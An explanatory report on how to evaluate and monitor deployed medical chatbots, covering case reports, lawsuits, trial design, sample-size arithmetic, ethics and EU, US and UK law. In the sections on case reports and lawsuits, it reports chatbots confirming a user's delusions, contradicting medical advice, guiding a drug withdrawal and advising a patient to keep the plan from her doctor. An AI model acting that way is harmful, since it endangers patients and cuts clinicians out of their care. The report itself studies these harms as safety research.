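Better clinical notes would help with part of this problem. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of a note with little clinical value. It suggests recording how long the patient uses the chatbot each day, what for, and whether it has changed any important beliefs or treatment decisions. If staff asked every patient these questions, researchers could compare chatbot users with non-users instead of relying on patients who happen to mention a chatbot.

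### Incident databases and case reports

Some websites collect reports of harm from the public and the press. Reiter names HumanLine, which publishes personal stories, and the AI Incident Database, which is much larger but less carefully edited. Few people know about either, so the number of reports depends on publicity as well as on the amount of harm.

Counting the entries can be misleading too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. It has an entry about the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). This single entry covers 38 patients, while an entry in other databases may describe one person. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions 54,000 patients but not the 38, so a reader could easily think the harm was far more widespread. The monitor also classifies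 chatbot use as having "directly led" to harm, although the researchers stress that they have not shown this.

Case reports in medical journals are more reliable, because a clinician has examined the patient. The best ones include the conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats show the chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs, so the chatbot was at most a contributing cause. But the excerpts are direct evidence of what it wrote, which the doctors in the bromide case did not have.

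A case of suspected harm is much harder to interpret without the chatbot conversation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents reported that he was increasingly secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have been reinforcing his delusions, but withdrawal and secrecy are also common in psychosis.

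### Lawsuits and the logs they bring to light

A lawsuit can reveal more about a single case than any of these sources. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), she had trouble with her memory and speech, feared that this would keep her from finding a job, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. Her family alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. They also allege that it described her seizures and other symptoms as part of her recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

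The New York Times obtained the logs. Its investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), reports that Wan sent more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She asked about coming off the drug at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), adds that she and the chatbot exchanged more than 270,000 messages in three years. After she stopped taking the drug, she asked whether to restart it, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. OpenAI responded that it has since retired the model and that newer models are better.

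Even a log this complete does not establish what caused Wan's death. Her drugs no longer controlled her epilepsy, and she sometimes had several seizures a day. People with uncontrolled seizures already have a higher risk of sudden death, so a court will have to decide how much the chatbot's advice added to that risk.

The case also shows a weakness in screening one conversation at a time. A reply that calls a symptom normal may look harmless to someone who does not know that the user has been cutting her dose for weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes a similar argument about mental health, where a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. The jAImes team could not have seen such a pattern because it had no way to connect one user's conversations. A company whose users log in could connect them, but doing so would take away some of the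 users' privacy.

Lawsuits are a very selective sample of harm because the injury has to be serious, somebody has to suspect the chatbot, and the family usually needs access to the conversations. If a chatbot tells a woman that a lump is harmless and her doctor finds cancer three months later, she may never connect the two. A complaint also presents only one side. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers the July 2026 lawsuit by the man who had a blood clot in his lung. It reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, which addresses who is responsible but not whether the advice was dangerous.

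### Measuring risk without the companies' logs

Hospitals could investigate the risk without waiting for companies to release their data. They could use a case-control study, which compares people who had a bad outcome with similar people who did not. For example, nurses could ask 200 heart attack patients who came to hospital late and 200 who came promptly whether they had first asked a chatbot about their symptoms.

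Suppose that 40 of the 200 late patients and 20 of the 200 prompt ones had used a chatbot. The odds of use would be 40/160 = 0.25 in the late group and 20/180 = 0.11 in the prompt group, so the odds ratio would be 2.25. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 4.0, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use chatbots in total.

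Chatbot use might still not be the cause. People with mild or puzzling symptoms are probably more likely both to ask a chatbot and to delay going to hospital, so the researchers would have to compare patients whose symptoms were similar. The researchers would also miss anyone who took a chatbot's advice to wait and died at home.

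## Are field trials worth their ethical and practical costs?

A case-control study examines harm that has already happened, so it adds no risk, whereas a field trial gives people a chatbot that may hurt them. The University of Oxford (2026) nevertheless argued, when announcing the role-play study by Bean and colleagues, that chatbots should go through real-world tests before release, as new medicines do. Few medical AI products have gone through such tests. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for just three devices. Most of the 1,357 devices analyse scans and other images rather than talk to patients.

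There are good reasons to hesitate before running a field trial. If a chatbot on trial tells a man that his chest pain can wait, he may die because he agreed to help with research. Trials also tend to leave out the people whom bad advice could harm most. The AMIE researchers excluded pregnant patients because of constraints from the hospital's ethics committee, and mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them, even in simulation. Results may also come too late to be useful. The AMIE study, which used Gemini 2.5 models, ended in November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. By then Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash.

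When a company skips the trial, its first users take the same risk with no doctor watching, usually without knowing that nobody has measured it. AMIE talked to 100 people who had signed a consent form, while more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. Lange and colleagues studied jAImes, a Parkinson's chatbot that went public without a formal safety test and then missed a suicidal user. They acknowledge that "no monitoring result can retroactively remove that exposure".

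Withholding a useful chatbot also does harm, but that harm is harder to see. Someone who lives hours from a doctor and never learns that her symptoms are urgent won't appear in any incident database. Reiter wants much better safety data but still thinks it would be a mistake to abandon health chatbots.

### Trial first or release first

An example shows what the choice to run a trial depends on. Suppose a chatbot would have a million users a year for five years. Without it, 2 in 1,000 of them would have a serious health event each year. The chatbot is equally likely to raise that to 3 or lower it to 1. Finding out which would require a year-long trial with about 40,000 people in each group.

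| Policy | If the chatbot is harmful | If it is helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once and never find out | 5,000 extra events | 5,000 fewer | No change |
| Run the trial, then release only if it helps | About 40 extra, all in the trial | About 4,000 fewer | About 2,000 fewer |
| Release at once and learn the answer from monitoring after a year | 1,000 extra | 5,000 fewer | 2,000 fewer |

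On these figures, early release with good monitoring does as well on average as a trial. But the monitoring would have to detect a rise from 2 to 3 events per 1,000 without a comparison group, among people who fall ill for many reasons. No one could have detected such a rise from the jAImes logs or the Danish psychiatric records. If monitoring took three years to find the harm, the average benefit would fall to 1,000 events prevented. A trial also limits the harm from a bad chatbot to about 40 people, who agreed to take the risk.

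The result changes if there is already strong evidence that the chatbot helps. If the chance that it helps is 90%, immediate release would prevent 4,000 events on average and a trial about 3,600, because the year's delay would now lead to more events than the trial is likely to prevent. A developer who wants to skip the trial therefore needs good evidence, beyond test scores, that the chatbot improves health.

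### Consent, and when researchers may do without it

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves and what could go wrong before they decide whether to join. Before signing an electronic consent form, patients in the AMIE study received an information sheet that described the risks and said that refusing would not affect their care. Consent protects people, but it also makes a study less like ordinary use, because participants choose to join and know that someone is watching.

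Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by asking an ethics committee to waive consent. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) permits this for studies under FDA rules if the committee finds that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
- if it uses information that identifies people, researchers could not practicably do without that information
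- the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare
- where appropriate, participants will receive relevant information afterwards

Before this rule took effect in January 2024, FDA allowed exceptions only in certain life-threatening situations, emergency research and some military operations.

A study that only uses old chatbot logs could plausibly meet all five conditions. A trial that assigns people to an unsupervised chatbot for advice on urgent symptoms probably could not, since its purpose is to find out whether the chatbot does serious harm. A common risk is not necessarily a small one, so a company could not justify the trial just by arguing that it adds nothing to the risk millions of people already take every day. The second condition is another obstacle, because an app can easily ask its users for permission.

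### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals constantly change how they work and check whether the change helped, without asking an ethics committee each time. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, distinguishes this quality improvement from research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Adopting a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then counting the errors is quality improvement. If a hospital introduces an untested treatment and collects patient data to find out how well it works, the project may also be research. An intention to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research.

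By this standard, a clinic is probably doing research if it puts a new chatbot on its website and counts missed emergencies to learn whether the chatbot is safe. Practice varies, even for studies in which the AI's output cannot affect care. A hospital in Singapore classed its test of a chatbot as quality assessment and decided it needed no ethics approval. In the UK, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar study that hospital managers approved as a "service evaluation". In the US, such studies are likely to go through a faster form of ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

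The timing of an ethics review can matter more than what the review is called. The jAImes team observed users from November 2025 to March 2026 as part of routine monitoring. The ethics committee in Würzburg considered the study in June 2026 and raised no objections. By then the committee could still protect the privacy of the logs, but it was too late to ask how the chatbot would respond to somebody in crisis.

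The HHS rules also cover only research that the department conducts or supports, and research at institutions that have agreed to follow them. A company that funds its own research may fall outside them, although FDA rules can still apply if its chatbot counts as a medical device. A hospital might therefore need months of paperwork to study a chatbot in 100 patients, even though the company that makes the chatbot already offers it to millions of people without an ethics review.

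### Genuine uncertainty about which group is better off

Assigning patients to groups at random is fair only if experts are unsure which group will do better, a condition research ethicists call equipoise. For chatbots in general, that condition seems to hold. People in the Oxford study chose the right level of care about as often with a chatbot as without one, and the Penda trial's results were consistent with both a benefit and a small harm.

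Equipoise can exist for most patients but not all. ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day or two, so it would be hard to justify sending people with asthma to that version without a safeguard. Researchers could exclude them, or show everyone with breathing trouble an emergency warning before the chat begins.

The comparison group must also receive acceptable care. If a clinic already has a nurse who answers the phone, a trial shouldn't take her away from half the patients to make the chatbot look good. Where there is no nurse or doctor, people may understandably feel that it is cruel to deny anyone the chatbot, but this assumes that the chatbot works. An independent committee that sees the results as they arrive can stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

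### The duty to step in

A researcher who sees a participant in danger has to act, even if doing so spoils the measurement. AMIE's supervisors could end a chat if they saw immediate danger, and they left smaller errors for the conversation afterwards. This worked because a doctor was present during the chat. Someone who reads the transcript a week later has the same duty, but may no longer be able to help.

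jAImes shows how privacy can conflict with this duty. Its anonymity may encourage people to write about suicide, but nobody can phone them or find out later whether they came to harm. An anonymous study can count dangerous answers but not injuries.

A service could let users leave a phone number for emergencies. Those who didn't would stay anonymous, but the people in the worst state might be the least likely to leave one.

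When researchers know who their participants are, they have to protect what the participants type. At the Boston hospital, one member of staff removed all identifying details from AMIE's transcripts by hand, and a researcher checked them before they went to Google. This is manageable for 100 transcripts, but if each person spent ten minutes per transcript, 23,500 transcripts would take them nearly 8,000 hours in total. Researchers running a large trial would have to use software for most of this work and tell participants that it might miss some identifying details.

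### What AMIE's 100 conversations cost

The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. A coordinator screened patients every day, sent invitations through the clinic's website and followed up by phone. Although 140 people agreed by phone to take part, 20 never completed the consent form and six didn't turn up for the chat. Of the remaining 114, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, five because AMIE's system failed, and two because their real concern was one the study excluded. The other 100 completed a chat, about one for every 15 urgent visits.

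Recruitment was slower than the researchers expected, so midway through they raised the payment per chat from $25 to $50. Even so, these payments totaled at most $5,000. Staffing was the larger expense, because a doctor watched every chat and talked to the patient afterwards, and many patients first needed help logging in and sharing their screen. Older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

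After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, expecting little loss of quality. None of the 100 chats had an event serious enough to stop it, but each version of the system handled only 50 of them. For either version alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of such events, rather than the 3% it gives for 100 chats with a single system.

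Some field trials are much faster than AMIE's. *Conversational Medical AI* (Beaucoté, Whitbeck and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested the chatbot Mo on 926 cases in three weeks. Mo handled 298 complete conversations, about 30 times AMIE's weekly rate. The experiment ran inside a medical chat service that patients already used, with physicians supervising the chatbot. Much of the practical burden of AMIE's trial came from building a study around a clinic that didn't work by chat.

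### How many people a trial needs

To compare the rate of an event in two groups of equal size, researchers can estimate the number of people in each group with this formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

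Suppose 1% of people have a serious event without the chatbot and 2% with it. The part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, n rises to about 23,500. The chatbot doubles the risk in both cases, but the second trial has to be about ten times larger because the event is ten times rarer.

At the AMIE study's recruitment pace, one clinic would need about 27 years to recruit the 4,600 people for the smaller trial. If watching a chat and talking to the patient took an hour, supervising the chatbot group would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of one doctor's full-time work. The larger trial would take about 12 years of full-time work. Live supervision is therefore practical for a first study but not for one large enough to measure rare harm.

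The formula assumes that every participant is independent of the others. That assumption fails when researchers assign whole clinics or clinicians to a group, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if the doctor makes no difference and 1 if all of a doctor's patients have the same result. With m patients per doctor, researchers multiply the sample size by:

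1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Penda's trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If the ICC were 0.01, the multiplier would be 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, and the number of patients needed per group would rise from 2,300 to nearly 4,500. The trial, which was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, had about 4,700 per group. With 20 patients per clinician, the multiplier would be only 1.19 and about 2,750 patients per group would be enough, but the trial would need almost three times as many clinicians. A trial that assigns individual people to a chatbot on their own phones mostly avoids the need for these extra patients.

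### Silent running beside clinicians

In a silent trial, an AI system works on real cases as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output before deciding what to do. *The silent trial* describes an AI model, not a chatbot, that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the model scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients, so doctors relying on it would have been acting on guesses. The patients' ages and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for such differences, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

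Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, used a version of this method at Singapore General Hospital, the hospital that had classed its chatbot test as quality assessment. PEACH uses 35 of the hospital's own protocols to answer staff questions about preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors had to make their decisions as usual before they could ask PEACH the same question and compare its answer with their own.

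PEACH answered 78 of 80 questions correctly. The researchers later asked it each question twice more, and 232 of the 240 total answers were correct. They judged that four of the eight wrong answers could have caused major harm, and three of those four were the same mistake. A patient took empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that can cause ketoacidosis around the time of surgery, and PEACH advised stopping it one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol gave the right rule for the whole class of drugs but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the protocol, PEACH answered correctly all three times. The staff had already made their decision, so the team could find and fix the mistake without affecting the patient's care.

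Ke and colleagues report that the updated PEACH was 97.9% accurate, significantly above their target of 95%. Their calculation treats 240 answers to 80 questions as independent and includes the corrected answers to the question that had revealed the fault. For the original 80 answers, the plausible range for accuracy is about 91% to 99%, so the true accuracy could be below the target.

Running a chatbot silently does not test its effect on people. PEACH's users had already made their decisions, so its answers could neither mislead nor help them. Two junior doctors rated PEACH's answers, and in 95% of their ratings they judged that the answer would help them decide better or faster. But when doctors used PEACH in a later randomised trial, it did not significantly reduce the time they spent on documentation overall (Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical and economic impact of a large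 language model in perioperative medicine*).

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial's 272 consultations came from only 14 doctors. In 26 consultations, the doctor had access to PEACH but didn't use it, and the researchers counted these in the group without PEACH. If doctors skipped it when a case was simple or they were in a hurry, the two groups were no longer comparable.

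Silent trials suit assistants for clinicians much better than chatbots for patients, because a chatbot can't question a patient silently. A clinic could give the chatbot messages that patients have already sent and compare its draft replies with the nurse's, but the patients couldn't answer its questions. Silent trials also have an ethical problem. If the chatbot flags a danger that the doctor missed and nobody reads its output for a month, the patient goes without a warning that the chatbot had already produced. Somebody outside the treating team should check the most urgent alerts each day.

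Hospitals have little guidance on field trials. A review of silent trials, described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that methods varied enormously and that some trials gave no details of how the AI performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

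### Small pilots and stepped release

AMIE's researchers paused after ten patients to check that the supervision worked. Ten patients are enough to discover that a video link fails or that a supervisor can't interrupt, but too few to learn much about the chatbot. Even if one chat in 20 contained a dangerous error, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten chats.

After a pilot, developers can release a chatbot in steps. *AI is already in the theatre of war* (Prigg, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for chatbots that would advise medical teams in war zones. The process would start with simulations involving local staff, and the chatbot would then run silently. Clinical use would expand gradually, and only after the chatbot had met safety thresholds set in advance and passed an independent review.

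Releasing a chatbot in steps limits how many people it can harm if it is unsafe. Suppose the first step allows 300 conversations, the second 3,000 and the third 30,000, and clinicians look for dangerous answers at each step. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 200 has a 22% chance of getting through the first step without giving any. In the second step it would give about 15, and the developers would stop the release. If it were released to a million people at once and each had one conversation, it would give about 5,000. The calculation assumes that the clinicians find every dangerous answer, which would mean reading all 3,000 conversations in the second step.

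Counting bad answers doesn't show whether people end up healthier. If the developers choose at random which clinics or users get the chatbot first, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Everyone gets the chatbot in the end, which partly answers the objection to withholding it. But the comparison lasts only until the last group joins, so it can't detect harm that appears later.

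## What an evaluation of a deployed medical chatbot should include

A stepped release ends once everyone has access to the chatbot, but the evaluation has to continue for as long as the chatbot is in use, because developers will keep changing it and people will keep asking it questions that nobody tested. The table lists the components an evaluation should include and the failure each one guards against.

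| Component | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Stated use and exclusions | People rely on the chatbot for something nobody tested, such as changing a dose |
| Written tests in more than one format | The score reflects the way the test asks for an answer |
| Tests with human users | The chatbot knows the answer, but its users end up with the wrong one |
| Staged release with stopping rules | A dangerous fault reaches everybody at once |
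| Clinician review of flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest | The automatic screening misses dangerous answers |
| Live checks of crisis responses | A suicidal user gets no help, and nobody notices for months |
| Results by language, age and health literacy | A good average hides a group that the chatbot serves badly |
| Links to health outcomes | The answers look safe, but people come to harm |
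| Retesting after each change of model or prompt | An update creates a new fault or brings back an old one |
| Independent judges | The seller decides which errors count |
| Public reporting | Bad results stay inside the company |

### Before release

The statement of intended use should specify who the chatbot is for, which questions it should answer and which it should decline. The Parkinson's chatbot jAImes has instructions not to recommend treatment, but Lange and colleagues found that 46% of its conversations touched on medicines. Evaluators should therefore also test the chatbot on questions it should decline, and check that it declines them and tells the person where to get help.

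The format of a written test can raise or lower a chatbot's score, so evaluators should run every case in at least two formats, such as a forced choice and a scripted conversation. They should publish the results for each format separately, because an average could hide failures in the format closest to ordinary use.

In tests with human users, evaluators should compare the level of care people decide to seek with and without the chatbot. The users should include older people and people who find medical text hard to follow.

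Developers should write the stopping rules before anyone uses the chatbot. For example, they might accept a critical event in one conversation out of 500. Clinicians would read all of the first 1,000 conversations, and the release would stop if they confirmed six critical events. A chatbot at the acceptable rate would produce about two, and the rule would stop it less than 2% of the time. A chatbot with five times that rate would produce about ten, and the rule would stop it 93% of the time. For some events, such as ignoring a user who talks of suicide, a single case should stop the release.

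### After release

Evaluators should check crisis responses on the live product, because the software around a model can fail even when the model works. An automatic check should examine every message as it arrives. Evaluators can also send invented crisis messages from a test account every week to find faults before they affect someone in danger.

Breaking results down by group requires data that many operators lack. Users gave their age group in only 11% of jAImes conversations, and Lange and colleagues did not assess whether the chatbot served some groups worse than others. Some groups will also have few conversations to review. If clinicians read 300 conversations, only 30 of them in Turkish, and find nothing wrong in those 30, critical events could still occur in as many as one in ten Turkish conversations. Evaluators should therefore read extra conversations from smaller groups. Logs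 rarely show users' health literacy, meaning how well they can understand and use medical information, so evaluators will have to get that evidence from volunteers.

Privacy law is less of an obstacle to detecting bias than it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias if no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The regulation does not require them to look for bias.

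An operator can learn about outcomes by asking users for permission to contact them a week later to find out what they did and whether they needed urgent care. A hospital or insurer could link consenting users to their medical records. An anonymous service such as jAImes can do neither, so it has to rely on studies in which hospitals ask patients about chatbots.

After each change of model or prompt, developers should repeat the written and simulated tests and add test cases based on every critical event clinicians have found so far. The developer of jAImes replaced one of its two language models soon after the study ended, so the finding that 4% of supposedly good conversations contained a critical event describes a version no longer in use. Suppliers also retire old models, so an operator may have to retest even if it did not choose to change anything.

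Judges should be independent from the start of the process. Independent neurologists made the final decisions about jAImes, but the developer had written the screening model's instructions, and Lange, who designed the evaluation, chose which flagged conversations the neurologists would see. The random sample was the only set they reviewed that nobody had hand-picked.

A public report should give the dates, the chatbot's version, the number of conversations clinicians read and the number of critical events of each type. It should also describe what the developers changed as a result. The jAImes team published its screening instructions in full, so others can criticise or reuse them without seeing anyone's conversation.

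### One month of monitoring

A hypothetical chatbot holds 10,000 conversations in a month. Automatic screening flags 1,000 of them, about the same share as for jAImes, and clinicians read all 1,000. They also read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,000 and find no critical event in that sample.

By the rule of three, the true rate among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. The number of critical events among them could therefore be as high as about:

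9,000 × 3/300 = 90

If the clinicians read 900 and again find nothing, the limit falls to:

9,000 × 3/900 = 30

Reviewing the extra 600 conversations at five minutes each would take 50 hours, but it would make the clinicians much more likely to notice a problem. If the 9,000 conversations contained 30 critical events, the chance that a sample included none of them would be more than a third with 300 conversations but only about 4% with 900.

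If the clinicians found three critical events in the 900 conversations, the best estimate for all 9,000 would be 30, with a plausible range from about 10 to 88. The upper end is only slightly lower than it would be after a sample of 300 with no critical events, but the developers would have three errors to repair.

A small operator can spread the reading over several months. If clinicians read 300 conversations a month for three months and find nothing, they will have read 900 in total, and the limit on the rate will be the same 0.33%. If the model or prompt changes, the count has to start again, because the earlier conversations are weak evidence about the current version.

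These limits assume that clinicians recognise every critical event. To test that, two clinicians should independently read some of the same conversations, as the jAImes team plans to do. It would also make sense to sample extra conversations about medicines, where the jAImes screening failed, and report them separately.

### What existing guidance leaves out

Researchers have several checklists for reporting studies of medical AI. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for small, early studies in which an AI system supports decisions about real patients. It covers the system's version, its errors, any harm to patients and how well people could use the system. It suits a study like AMIE's much better than a study of a chatbot that people use alone at home, and it does not cover monitoring after the study ends.

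The TRIPOD-LLM checklist (2025) applies to studies that develop or test language models in healthcare, and calls for details such as the prompts and how people judged the output. CHART (2025) covers only studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its items include the exact model, the prompts and the dates of the tests. Such details make a study much easier to interpret, but neither checklist requires researchers to use a second test format, recruit human users or find out whether anyone was harmed. For example, a report on the January test of ChatGPT Health could include the prompt, as a checklist might require, without showing how much the prompt affected the result.

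The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind today's chatbots, recommends that governments require independent audits of models once they are in large-scale use, and that the auditors publish results by age, race and disability. The guidance has no legal force, and it does not specify how many conversations auditors should read or what should make an operator withdraw a chatbot.

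In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani criticizes companies for releasing chatbots without agreed benchmarks for preventing harm. She has developed 36 of her own, which score answers for incompleteness, deceptiveness, inaccuracy and potential to harm. These could improve written tests, particularly for detecting omissions, but they assess only the answer, not what a person does with it.

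### How an "information only" chatbot can fall outside medical-device law

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. According to Lange and colleagues, an external legal assessment concluded that jAImes is not a medical device in the EU, because its purpose is to give general information about Parkinson's disease rather than to diagnose, monitor or treat an individual. If jAImes began to track symptoms or give personal advice, it would need a new assessment.

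Information and advice are hard to separate in practice. When jAImes recommended a drug for tremor, for example, a patient could easily have taken that as personal advice, whatever the chatbot's stated purpose.

A disclaimer doesn't always protect a company. Under the EU's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a company that promotes its product for high-risk uses cannot escape the high-risk rules just by excluding those uses in its terms of service, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*. Marketing also matters in the US, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A company that advertises a chatbot for checking symptoms may therefore find it hard to argue that the chatbot only provides information.

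Lange and colleagues argue that monitoring is "no less necessary" for chatbots that fall just outside medical device law. Their results support this, since all nine critical events came from a chatbot that is not legally a medical device.

### The law in December 2026

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the safety requirements for those systems, but not Article 72. The delayed rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include some emergency triage systems.

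It is unclear how much Article 72 requires in the meantime. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it, and the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73, as already binding on providers of AI in regulated products, including medical devices. But a provider could argue that its chatbot can't be high-risk until the rules that define the term apply to it. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

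EU device law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products. Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* reproduces an earlier text of Article 72 that lets them add the AI monitoring to their existing plan. Under that text, a binding template for monitoring plans was due by February 2026. The EU has now replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

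US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four conditions:

- the software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it makes recommendations to healthcare professionals
- those professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations

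An assistant for doctors that cites its sources might meet all four criteria. A chatbot for patients fails the third, but a company may still keep it outside FDA review by presenting it as a source of general information or a wellness product. FDA issued new guidance on wellness products and decision support on 6 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) reports that many products that analyse biometric data can now avoid review if they make no explicit medical claims. On 7 January, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

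For products that count as devices, the FDA favours oversight throughout their use, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These duties don't cover a general chatbot that is not a device, even if many people ask it about their health.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, says that since June 2025 manufacturers have had to follow a monitoring plan, investigate and report serious problems, and regularly review their device's safety. When a national commission on AI in healthcare called for evidence, 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a random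 sample of the public.

The commission published its recommendations in September 2026. Under one of them, a new AI model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation only after it had performed safely with real patients. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (MHRA, 2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and a way for the public to look up safety incidents involving a particular device. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. These are still plans, so manufacturers' duties remain those from 2025. The proposals for monitoring and public information concern medical devices, so they might not cover a chatbot that only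 provides information.

### Who should run the monitoring, and who should pay

Operators are in the best position to monitor a chatbot, because they hold the conversations and can repair faults quickly. Lange and colleagues consider monitoring the responsibility of whoever deploys the system. But operators have the most to lose from a bad result. Ruani wants independent standards that regulators enforce, as they do for medicines. She cites a survey by the Alan Turing Institute in which three-quarters of UK respondents wanted regulators, not companies, to be in charge of oversight.

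Even with public support, monitoring needs staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the UK commission, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, argues in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that no single organisation can be responsible for managing the risks. It also asks for clear lines of accountability. These are essential if several organisations share the task, because each may otherwise assume that another is reading the conversations.

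A reasonable arrangement is for the company to pay for the evaluation and hand over complete logs, while an outside body draws the random sample and chooses the clinicians. EU law already contains parts of this arrangement. Providers of some high-risk systems pay for independent assessments before release. The EU's AI Office, which supervises many chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, can appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules.

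Most operators could afford this review. In the imagined month, clinicians taking the larger sample would read 1,900 conversations. At five minutes each, that is about 160 hours, or full-time work for one clinician. jAImes had about 470 conversations a month, so clinicians could read every one in about 40 hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need a much lower limit on the rate of critical events. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would require reading 30,000 conversations, which would take 16 clinicians about a month. A free service with many users and little income would find it hardest to pay reviewers, and a public health system might reasonably pay them instead.

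### Compulsory incident reports

A legal duty to report incidents would reveal cases that never reach a court or a newspaper. The main objection is the burden on companies. The EU's July 2026 amendments cite higher-than-expected compliance costs. According to Covington, Bill Cassidy, who chairs the US Senate's health committee, argued that FDA's earlier guidance on decision support went beyond the law and stifled innovation. Neither complaint was specifically about incident reports, but a new reporting duty would probably meet the same resistance.

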